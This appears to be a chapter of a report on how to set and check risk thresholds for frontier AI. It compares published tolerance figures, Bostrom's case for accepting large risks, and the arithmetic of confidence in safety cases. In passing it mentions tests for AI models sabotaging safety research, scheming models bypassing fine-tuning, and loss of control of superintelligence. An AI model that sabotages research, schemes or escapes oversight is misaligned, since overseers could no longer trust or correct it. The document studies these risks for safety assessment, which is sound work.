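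Absolute risk is the total risk from a developer's systems, regardless of what other developers do. Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to what would exist without it. For harms that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit marginal risk. They would state the increase in percentage points rather than as a proportion, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

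The argument for using marginal risk is that withholding a model achieves little if attackers can already get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. Its weakness is that the result depends on the baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use different baselines, including human performance. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1 in 1,000 without any AI and 3 in 1,000 with the models now on the market, and that a new model would raise it to 3.2 in 1,000. The new model's marginal risk is 2.2 in 1,000 compared with a world without AI, but only 0.2 in 1,000 compared with the current market. It would therefore exceed a limit of 1 in 1,000 only if the baseline is a world without AI.

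If developers always compare a new model with the latest ones, risk can grow without any release breaking the limit. If each release adds a tenth to the existing risk, ten releases multiply it by 2.6. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call this a slippery slope. They object most to such comparisons for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because developers can't recall them the way they can shut off access to a closed model. Koessler and colleagues add that if companies include competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

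### Figures borrowed from other industries

In the press article *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that if people think a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown is acceptable, then an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

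Russell's starting figure of 1 in 10 million is stricter than the limits regulators set for core damage. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online compilation of safety standards, lists core-damage limits of 1 in 10,000 a year for the United States and Japan and 1 in 100,000 for France, Canada and others. It lists 1 in 10 million only as the French and Russian limit for a large release of radioactivity. According to Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Russell on another occasion put the accepted risk of a meltdown at 1 in a million and still arrived at 1 in 100 million for extinction. His extinction limits are therefore 10 to 100 times stricter than his meltdown limits. Applying the same ratio to the American core-damage limit would give an extinction limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

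The size of that step is a judgment, and arguably a lenient one. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, extinction would kill about eight million times as many. Keeping the expected number of deaths equal would mean lowering the tolerated probability from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 80 trillion.

Differences in units also make these figures hard to compare. Russell's multiple of 100,000 to a million implies that the present risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year. The same article quotes heads of AI companies who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, with no period stated. Spread over 20 years, even 10% is about 1 in 200 a year, five times the risk that Russell's multiple implies.

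His underlying argument depends less on the figures. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), Russell said companies complain that nobody could make a high-confidence statement about the safety of their systems. He attributed this to their choice of technology. He imagined an aviation industry that had bred ever larger birds instead of building aeroplanes, and a regulator that refused to certify the birds because they kept eating passengers or dropping them in the ocean. Russell would make developers prove in advance that a system will not cross certain red lines, such as copying itself without permission. In the notation used earlier, he wants a high *c* as well as a tiny *T*.

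The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, looked for precedents more systematically by surveying limits on "societal risk", the risk that a single event kills many people. For events with at least 1,000 deaths, IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* puts the maximum tolerance at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion a year. The level that regulators consider broadly acceptable is generally about 100 times lower. The paper reviews an early version of Anthropic's safety policy, which sorted models into levels with increasingly strict precautions. IAPS tentatively suggested tying two of those levels to these two ranges of risk, and thought Anthropic's own thresholds probably allowed more risk than either.

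A range that spans a factor of a million gives little guidance. The survey that Koessler and colleagues draw on shows how much risk limits can differ even between two careful countries. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, British limits on transporting dangerous substances treat a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. The corresponding Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels are 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. A developer can therefore find a precedent for almost any number. The sample safety case described in the first section sets a limit of 1 in 10 million a year, which is exactly in the middle of the IAPS range on a logarithmic scale.

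### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants researchers to calculate the probability of disaster before anyone builds artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that humans lose control of such a system. He and his colleagues hope to estimate it from experiments in which weaker models try to supervise stronger ones.

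The name comes from a story about the Manhattan Project. The physicist Edward Teller wondered whether the heat of an atomic explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and set fire to the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. According to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton decided to go ahead only if the chance of this was below three in a million.

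That figure is unreliable. Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give it as 3 in 100,000, while Horgan (2015), in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in three million. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, denied that there was ever such a threshold. *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, in Nautilus, quotes him as saying that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" and was impossible. The physicists had calculated that, at any temperature, burning air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it.

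If Bethe was right, the story is a poor precedent for a numerical tolerance, because the physicists had a theory that made one unnecessary. They could still have made a mistake in the calculation, and they called for further research in their report. But they doubted whether their claim of zero risk was correct, rather than predicting a small risk. Nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligent AI, so Tegmark's group has to rely on experiments.

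The Compton constant is also an estimate of the risk and not a limit on it. Someone still has to choose the *T* to compare it with, and the choice depends on how often people take the gamble. Engels and colleagues consider a world that faces the same probability *p* of losing control at regular intervals τ. The chance of still being in control after time *t*, and the "control half-life" after which that chance has fallen to 50%, are

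$$P(t) = (1-p)^{t/\tau}, \qquad t_{1/2} = \tau\,\frac{\ln \tfrac{1}{2}}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With one gamble a year, a 10% risk each time gives a half-life of 6.6 years, a 1% risk gives 69 years, and a risk of three in a million gives about 230,000 years.

### From a limit on risk to a limit on capability

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI propose no figure. They think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They would use a risk limit mainly to work out which capabilities should trigger extra safeguards.

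Suppose an AI model may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Analysts expect ten groups a year to attempt one, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of success. They judge that a model with good textbook knowledge would raise each group's chance to 1.5 in 10,000. That adds 10 × 0.00005, or 0.5 in 1,000, which is half the limit. A model that can also troubleshoot failed experiments would raise each group's chance to 4 in 10,000 and add 3 in 1,000, three times the limit. That ability therefore becomes the threshold, and the developer then only has to test for it, which is far easier than estimating the chance of an attack.

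Setting the limit beforehand also stops a company from seeing an estimate and then deciding that it is acceptable, but it gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting an attack into steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, and asking separate assessors about each, so that nobody can easily steer the overall estimate. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limit.

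Anterola and colleagues tried the approach on cyberattacks in July 2026. They measure risk as expected harm per year, which for each type of attack is the number of attempts *N* times the chance of success *P* times the damage per success *h*. AI's contribution is the difference it makes:

$$\Delta E = N_{\text{AI}}P_{\text{AI}}h_{\text{AI}} - N_0P_0h_0$$

They then scale the result according to who can use the model. For example, 10,000 attempts a year with a 2% success rate and $5 million of damage per success would cause $1 billion of damage a year. If a publicly available model raises the attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3%, the damage rises to $1.8 billion, so AI adds $0.8 billion. Restricting the model to vetted users might cut the addition to a quarter, or $0.2 billion. Releasing the weights might multiply it by 1.5, to $1.2 billion. Under a limit of $1 billion, the model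 would pass with public or restricted access but fail if the company released the weights.

Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative, and the underlying data are very uncertain. They estimate the world's cybercrime losses without AI at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $1 billion would be too small to detect within that range. For biological attacks, they found too little evidence to support any number. Expected harm also has a drawback as a unit because it counts a thousand small frauds the same as one disaster of equal total cost. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which proposes to quantify similar risks with networks of linked probabilities, notes that there are still no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable.

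Raman and colleagues, at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, also decline to give definitive likelihoods. They define intolerable risk broadly enough to include large-scale discrimination and economic loss, and concentrate on how to set a threshold when nobody can measure the risk well. Their main advice is that companies leave a margin by acting when a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk, without waiting for a severe one. For open-weight models, a company might set the threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. They also say companies should set some thresholds without taking safeguards into account, because users can get around nearly all of them.

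They also let developers choose how to treat uncertainty. Suppose the limit on uplift, meaning the help a model gives an attacker, is 10 percentage points, and a trial measures 6 points with a confidence interval from −2 to 14. The model passes if the developer compares the mean with the limit, but fails if the developer uses the upper end of the interval. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger trial when the interval includes the limit. If that trial measured 6 points with an interval from 3 to 9, the model would pass either way.

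### The proposals in common units

Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave the loosest of the cautious figures. In a 2025 podcast quoted in The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'*, she said she would expect the world in general to agree that getting the benefits of AI sooner isn't worth "whole number percentage risks" of destroying human civilisation. She gave this as a level that is clearly too high, so she might also reject risks below 1%.

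A total over 20 years is a convenient common unit, because it accommodates both yearly limits and one-off gambles.

| Proposal | Harm | Limit as stated | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion a year | 1 in 5 million to 1 in 50 million |
| IAPS, maximum | One event with 1,000 or more deaths | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year | 1 in 500 to 1 in 500 million |
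| IAPS, broadly acceptable | One event with 1,000 or more deaths | About 100 times lower | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 50 billion |
| Arthur Compton, as reported by Buck | Ignition of the atmosphere | Below 3 in a million for one test | Below 1 in 330,000, with a single test |
| Beth Barnes | Destruction of human civilisation | Below 1%, no period given | Below 1 in 100, if the 1% covers all 20 years |
| Koessler and colleagues; Raman and colleagues | Several | No figure | No conversion possible |

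Barnes's ceiling is at least 50,000 times higher than Russell's limit, although both concern roughly the end of humanity. The strictest IAPS figures are lower than Russell's even though they concern a harm millions of times smaller, which suggests that the precedents don't follow a consistent rule about severity. If society treated Barnes's 1% as a limit for the whole industry, dividing it among 50 systems as before would allow each a risk of only 1 in 5,000.

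### The case for accepting much more risk

None of these limits includes a value for the benefits of AI, which some economists and philosophers think could justify far larger risks. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses value as people get richer.

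A simple version shows how heavily. Let AI raise consumption by *g* = 10% a year and let the risk of extinction be δ = 1% a year. After *T* years, consumption has grown from 1 to *c* = *e*^(*gT*), and humanity has survived with probability *e*^(−δ*T*). If *u*(*c*) is the value of a year of life at consumption *c*, and extinction counts as zero, the planner maximises

$$e^{-\delta T}\,u(c), \qquad \text{which requires stopping when} \quad g\,c\,u'(c) = \delta\,u(c)$$

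At that point, the gain from another year of growth equals the loss from another year of risk. One person might have *u* = 6 + ln *c* and another *u* = 7 − 1/*c*. At today's consumption, both value a year of life at 6 and place the same value on a little extra money, so studies of how people trade money against small dangers today could not distinguish them. But the first would run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction, while the second would stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. For the second person, a year of life can never be worth more than 7, so even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of at most 1 in 7.

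Jones also found that the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI lowers death rates. Extra years of life are the same kind of good as the years at stake, so they don't lose value in the way that money does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom builds his argument on this. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy as long as

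$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40, \qquad \text{so} \quad x < 97\%$$

The 97% cut-off depends on its inputs. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Discounting future years at 3% a year, as Bostrom does in several of his later calculations, would lower it to 44%, because 1,400 expected years would be worth about 33 years today and 40 expected years about 18. The mild risk aversion he takes from health economics would, on its own, lower the cut-off only from 97% to about 93%.

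Bostrom's more practical question is how long to wait while researchers make the technology safer. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of them die in each year of delay. If the risk from launching now is 20%, waiting a year is worthwhile when it cuts that risk by more than about two percentage points. In most of his scenarios, the best delay is between a few months and several years. He generally favours moving quickly until the technology is ready, then pausing briefly before full deployment, when safety researchers can finally study the real system.

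The 97% figure comes from comparing launching superintelligence now with never having it, whereas Barnes compares having the benefits sooner with having them later. On her comparison, waiting is often better even in Bostrom's model, provided it makes the launch safer.

Bostrom also counts only people already alive. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that he has left out the perspective that aims to minimise existential risk, and that a final judgment would have to include it. His earlier work showed that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

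Bostrom's model also raises moral problems. He allows *x* to stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. Under the model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain to give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years, because 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. Few people would accept that deal. Whoever launches a superintelligence also makes the choice for everyone, unlike a patient who consents to surgery. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances.

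Smaller risks can look reasonable even without assuming such long lives. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole, and that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept still larger risks. Better safety techniques might not reduce the total risk, because they could persuade such people to deploy AGI earlier.

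### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

Both the cautious and the generous limits depend on someone being able to estimate the risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay republished in 2026 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that anyone can do this for extinction. They say a forecaster could convince a sceptic in three ways: by pointing to past cases, a theory, or personal judgment.

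Insurers can predict a driver's accidents from those of similar drivers, but extinction from AI has no similar past cases. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither helps much in predicting whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Theory can make up for missing cases when a system is purely physical, as with asteroid impacts, whereas AI has no such theory. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, and in Narayanan and Kapoor's view the resulting estimates make vague intuitions look like measurements.

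Published estimates of the probability of doom from AI vary widely. Axios lists the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Survey results are also hard to interpret. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a panel of 272 experts, which gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be over 85%. The risks surely overlap, but it is unclear whether the experts had such a total in mind. The study also asked the experts to estimate the risks, not to say how much risk they would accept.

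Koessler and colleagues regard unreliable estimates as the main argument against risk limits, and they respond by giving the limits a modest role. Companies accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, even if they don't write it down, and a rough number at least lets others criticize the choice. Raman and colleagues think the difficulty makes it more important for developers to try, and they ask for thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and err on the side of safety.

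These replies only partly answer the objection. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting in general and agree that such forecasts may help companies make their own decisions. They object to governments using them to restrict what people may do, for example by banning open models, because a state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, whoever wants a restriction must justify the number it relies on.

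Safety cases place the burden on the developer instead. The condition P(*R* ≤ *T*) ≥ *c* requires confidence that the risk is low, and an assessor can't have that confidence without some idea of how large the risk is. Someone who accepts everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about the estimates could therefore conclude either that governments have no grounds to intervene or, as Russell does, that no developer has grounds to proceed.

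## How confidence in single claims adds up to confidence in the whole

To determine whether they can be 95% confident that a risk is within tolerance, an assessor has to judge how well the evidence supports each claim in the safety case and then work out what those judgments imply for the claim at the top. Probability theory has exact rules for both steps, but they require inputs that are hard to get, and using the wrong rule to combine claims can produce a badly misleading overall figure.

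### What a clean test result shows

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a new model isn't misaligned. Before any testing, an assessor puts the chance of misalignment, called the prior, at 10%. The developer then tests the model, and it passes. The test never raises a false alarm, and the share of misaligned models it catches is called its detection rate.

Imagine 1,000 such models, of which 100 are misaligned. A test with a 50% detection rate catches 50 of these and passes the other 950 models, including 50 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50 in 950 chance of being misaligned, or 5.3%. For a prior *m* and a detection rate *d*, the formula is

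$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{clean result}) = \frac{m(1-d)}{m(1-d) + (1-m)}$$

| Detection rate | Misaligned models that pass, out of 100 | Chance of misalignment after a clean result | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 5.3% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1% | 10 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.11% | 100 |

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a clean result is if the model is fine than if it is misaligned. Fine models always pass this test and misaligned ones pass with probability 1 − *d*, so the ratio is 1/(1 − *d*). The assessor multiplies the starting odds by this ratio. If those odds are 9 to 1 that the model is fine, a clean result with a ratio of 10 raises them to 90 to 1.

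The conclusion also depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 50%, a clean result on the 90% test leaves a 9.1% chance of misalignment. With a prior of 1%, it leaves 0.1%. Two assessors who agree about the test can therefore differ by a factor of 90 in their estimates of the chance that the model is misaligned.

Rare false alarms would hardly weaken the evidence from a pass. If the 90% test also flagged 10% of aligned models, the chance of misalignment after a pass would be 1.2% instead of 1.1%. But a failed test would no longer prove that a model is misaligned, because a flagged model would be equally likely to be aligned or misaligned.

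Even the weakest test in the table leaves the assessor 94.7% confident that the model is fine, just short of a 95% standard, but most of that confidence was there before the test. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want assessors to judge the weight of a piece of evidence separately from their confidence in the claim. Evidence has weight only if it helps distinguish the claim from its opposite. One measure of weight, dating back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime codebreaking, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. With base-10 logarithms, the three tests have weights of 0.3, 1 and 2.

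Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that checks whether other software has passed its tests. The program worked well on the previous version of the software. If the requirements have changed, that record may be just as likely whether or not the program can judge the new ones. In that case, even an impressive record has zero weight as evidence that the program will work on the new version.

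Real tests rarely come with a known detection rate. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab, and found no confirmed case. To turn this result into a probability, an assessor would have to know what share of models prone to sabotage would have attempted it in these tests and been caught. A developer could estimate this by training some models to misbehave and counting how many the test catches, but these models may be easier to catch than ones that went wrong by accident.

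A clean test result is much weaker evidence of alignment when the test's detection rate is uncertain. If the assessor thinks it equally likely that the test catches 50% or 99% of misaligned models, its expected miss rate is 25.5%. With a 10% prior probability of misalignment, a clean result then leaves a 2.8% chance that the model is misaligned, about 25 times the chance if the 99% rate were certain.

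A second test helps only if it catches models that the first one misses. Two separate 90% tests would raise the odds from 9:1 to 900:1 if their misses were unrelated, but running the same test twice might add nothing. Barrett and colleagues apply this to a developer watching for new kinds of cyberattack, who could monitor criminal chat groups and also collect reports from companies' security teams. The value of the second source depends on how many attacks it reveals that the first does not.

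### Two rules for combining claims

Barrett and colleagues tested Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases, on the cyberattack example from the first section. The method first checks whether the argument is logically sound, and only then attaches probabilities to it. The first version of the method had two rules for combining the probabilities.

Suppose a claim follows if *n* smaller claims are all true, and an assessor's confidence in them is *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ. If the smaller claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is the product of the confidences:

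$$P(\text{all true}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

The other rule starts from the doubts, 1 − *p*. The argument can break down only if at least one smaller claim is false, and the probability of that is never more than the sum of the doubts. So

$$P(\text{all true}) \ge 1 - \big[(1-p_1) + (1-p_2) + \cdots + (1-p_n)\big]$$

With two claims at 90% each, the product is 81% and the sum of doubts gives at least 80%. The 1% gap is the chance that both claims are false, which the sum counts twice. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of both rules, but the sum of doubts gives a valid minimum even if the claims aren't independent.

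The claim that the developer would detect a new attack and shut the system down within seven days has seven components, counting side-claims. A side-claim is a condition the reasoning depends on, for example, that a test of the shutdown procedure resembled a real emergency. All the probabilities are hypothetical.

| Part of the argument | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
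|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new attack within a day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff update the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Staff take the system offline within a day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| The steps follow one another without delay | | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the last column gives 0.17, which Barrett and colleagues round to 0.2. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the other rule gives −0.5, which they raise to zero. A minimum of zero is compatible with any level of confidence in the seven-day claim, so it doesn't show that the claim is false.

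They then asked what it would take to be 95% confident in the seven-day claim. If all seven components are equally certain, each has to reach about 99.3% under either rule. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely hard, since some components are predictions about how executives will behave under pressure. The fragment is also only a small part of a complete safety case. Extending the calculation to longer arguments gives the following:

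| Components | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall | Overall, if each is at 99% (product) | Overall, if each is at 99% (sum of doubts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 93% | at least 93% |
| 20 | 99.74% | 82% | at least 80% |
| 100 | 99.95% | 37% | no useful minimum |

With 100 components, the assessor can be wrong about at most one component in 2,000. Few people can judge the reliability of a company's emergency procedures that well. Doubts that a developer has knowingly accepted add up in the same way. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) suggests that ten small unresolved warnings from a code-checking program might be acceptable when a hundred would not be.

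The 17% is the probability that every component of the argument holds, not the probability that the conclusion is true. If staff updated the safety case in two days instead of five, they could take two days over the shutdown and still meet the seven-day limit, even though the claim about shutting down within a day would be false. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the limit is still met when at least one component fails. Confidence in the seven-day claim is then 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.5, or almost 59%. Barrett and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the components are together sufficient for the conclusion and that each one is necessary.

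### Asking a language model for the probabilities

A figure like the 0.6 for monitoring usually comes from asking experts, and the Delphi method is a structured way to do this. Each expert gives an estimate, sees a summary of the others' answers and can then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues lacked the time and contacts to assemble a human panel, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and assigned them 40 professional roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel went through up to five rounds, stopping early if the estimates were close enough together. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to the copies whose answers changed least between rounds.

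They first tried the procedure on 100 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. This is encouraging, especially as the humans sometimes had more recent information. But if 30% of the events happened, a panel that answered 30% to every question would be perfectly calibrated without showing which events were more likely. The panel did give less extreme probabilities than the humans.

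Barrett and colleagues then used the procedure to estimate how likely eight published objections to the cyber safety case were to hold up. Seven received estimates between 62% and 73%, though they covered quite different concerns, such as that serious attacks may stay undisclosed and that evaluators may bias their choice of tasks under pressure. The eighth, that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning, received 19%. The narrow range among the other seven suggests that the panel may have treated almost any plausible objection as fairly likely.

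Ten repeat runs gave similar answers, and Barrett and colleagues count this reproducibility as a major advantage over human panels, but reproducible answers can still be wrong. Fifty copies of one model have the same training data and probably many of the same blind spots, whatever job titles they are given, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people. Barrett and colleagues could also check the answers to the forecasting questions, whereas nobody has a record of how often emergency shutdowns of AI systems go to plan. Stronger models would probably forecast better, but they would still lack that record. For now, Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts, perhaps with help from models.

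### Claims that depend on one another

If the same staff and budget support monitoring, updating the safety case and shutting the system down, the three are likely to succeed or fail together. In an argument where every part has to hold, this raises overall confidence. At the extreme, a single cause such as understaffing would account for every failure, and overall confidence would equal confidence in the weakest of the seven components, 60%. An assessor who doesn't know how the components are related can say only that overall confidence is between zero and 60%.

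The product rule is exact if each estimate assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. For example, an assessor would ask how likely staff are to shut the system down if they have detected the attack and updated the safety case. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby read the three main claims in Barrett's example this way and get 22% for the three together, leaving out the claim about delays.

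Both rules also penalise developers for breaking their claims into more detail. Suppose one developer writes a single claim that staff will shut the system down in time, and an assessor gives it 80%. A more careful developer splits it into three claims: that staff will recognise the emergency, that they will have the authority to act, and that the shutdown command will work. If the assessor gives each 90%, the product is 73%. The second safety case scores lower although it covers the same content and makes problems easier to find. Bloomfield and Rushby originally let assessors raise such totals by hand. Barrett and colleagues object that these corrections are subjective, which makes assessments hard to compare.

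Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. The totals sink as the argument grows, almost regardless of what the argument is. They now choose a rule according to why the smaller claims belong together. To show the difference, they apply several rules to the same three confidences, 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the three claims are related | Rule | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|
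| All must hold, and nobody knows how they depend on each other | Sum of doubts | at least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Product | 61% |
| Each step builds on the one before (90%, then 89%, then 95%) | Product of the conditional figures | 76% |
| Each covers a separate and equally important part of the risk | Average | 85% |
| They all cover the same ground | Highest of the three | 90% |
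| Each supports the whole claim independently of the others | Product of the doubts | 99.7% |

With nearly the same inputs, the remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150. An assessor who picks the wrong rule for combining confidence in single claims can therefore make a much larger error than one who misjudges a single claim by a few percentage points.

### Two lines of argument for the same conclusion

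The last rule in the table shows how a safety case can reach high confidence even though no single argument does. Suppose a developer has two reasons to believe that its model will not carry out a serious cyberattack: the model lacks the necessary skills, and the monitoring system would stop any attempt. Either reason would be enough by itself, and the assessor gives each a 90% chance of being correct. If the two are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so the assessor can be 99% confident that at least one is correct.

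Now suppose that the developer used the same software to record the results of the skills tests and the monitoring tests. There is a 5% chance that this software lost records of failures, in which case neither argument is worth anything. Each argument still has a 90% chance of holding up, so the chance that it fails for some reason of its own, when the software is fine, is 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%. The chance that both fail is

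$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^2 \approx 0.053$$

Confidence falls from 99% to 94.7%. A third argument that depends on the same software would raise it only to just under 95%, and adding more such arguments could never raise it above 95%. The developer would gain more by checking the software than by adding arguments. Shared flaws therefore raise total confidence when every claim has to hold, because the failures overlap, but lower it when one sound argument would be enough.

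When several lines of argument support the same claim, Bloomfield and Rushby add a side-claim that the lines are independent. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and a separate analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, together they give 99.5%. But if the assessor is only 90% sure of that independence, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%.

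That result is strange because it is lower than the 95% from testing alone. The multiplication treats the evidence as worthless whenever the methods are not independent. In the worst case, the second method repeats what the first has shown, and the assessor still has the 95% from testing. A fairer total would be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

Assessors can also go wrong by counting the prior twice. The test with a 50% detection rate left a 5.3% chance of misalignment. A second test of the same quality, with unrelated misses, would raise the odds that the model is aligned from 18:1 to 36:1, leaving a 2.7% chance of misalignment. Multiplying 5.3% by 5.3% would instead give 0.28%, about a tenth of the correct figure, because both doubts already include the assessor's favourable prior. Assessors can multiply doubts only if they are separate ways for the arguments to fail, as in the cyberattack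 example.

Shared flaws may become more common if AI does more of the work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that research by AI agents would contain undetected systematic errors, even if the agents were not attempting sabotage. Someone could also combine correct results incorrectly and reach an overconfident safety assessment. If copies of one model wrote both lines of argument, an assessor would have little reason to treat their errors as unrelated.

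### The case against putting numbers on confidence

Many people who work on safety cases distrust all such calculations. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one positively. The most thorough criticism is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, in which two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016), examined 12 techniques. They tried to reproduce the inventors' published examples, then changed some details to see whether the answers still made sense. They found implausible results for nine of the 12. Two of the others had no example they could reproduce, and the example for the third was unsuitable for the purpose.

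Several techniques for combining confidence can let good evidence about one thing hide bad evidence about another. Graydon and Holloway took an argument that a system was safe from 21 hazards and replaced the evidence about one hazard with nearly worthless evidence. The score for the whole argument fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, which still counted as acceptable. When they then described 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.08, so the verdict depended on how the analyst had divided up the hazards.

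Another technique gave 89% confidence in a system's safety when the analyst was 85% sure that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered that 85% to 0.1%, the technique still gave 86%. A third technique could rate a list of hazards as highly trustworthy even if two hopelessly incompetent engineers had compiled and checked it, because it had analysts report whether there was information about the engineers' competence, not whether the engineers were competent.

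Bloomfield and Rushby say their new method avoids the counterexamples that Graydon and Holloway found, but one of its rules can hide a gap in a similar way. When separate claims cover separate hazards, the rule averages the confidence in each claim, weighted by that hazard's share of the risk. In their example, the weights are 60%, 30% and 10%, the confidences are 90%, 95% and 80%, and the average is 90.5%. If the developer had no evidence about the last hazard, the average would still be 82.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby rely on their separate check of logical soundness to reject such a case before anyone calculates the average. This protects the final decision only if people don't look at the average on its own.

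Graydon and Holloway's deeper objection is that nobody had shown that the techniques worked. Most inventors offered an example with a plausible answer. One team ran an experiment with 31 master's students but used the same data to set up the technique and to assess it. Another surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that its technique would make assessments more accurate, though they had no data on whether it did. The techniques also lacked trustworthy inputs, because nobody had measured how strongly a given kind of evidence supports a given kind of claim.

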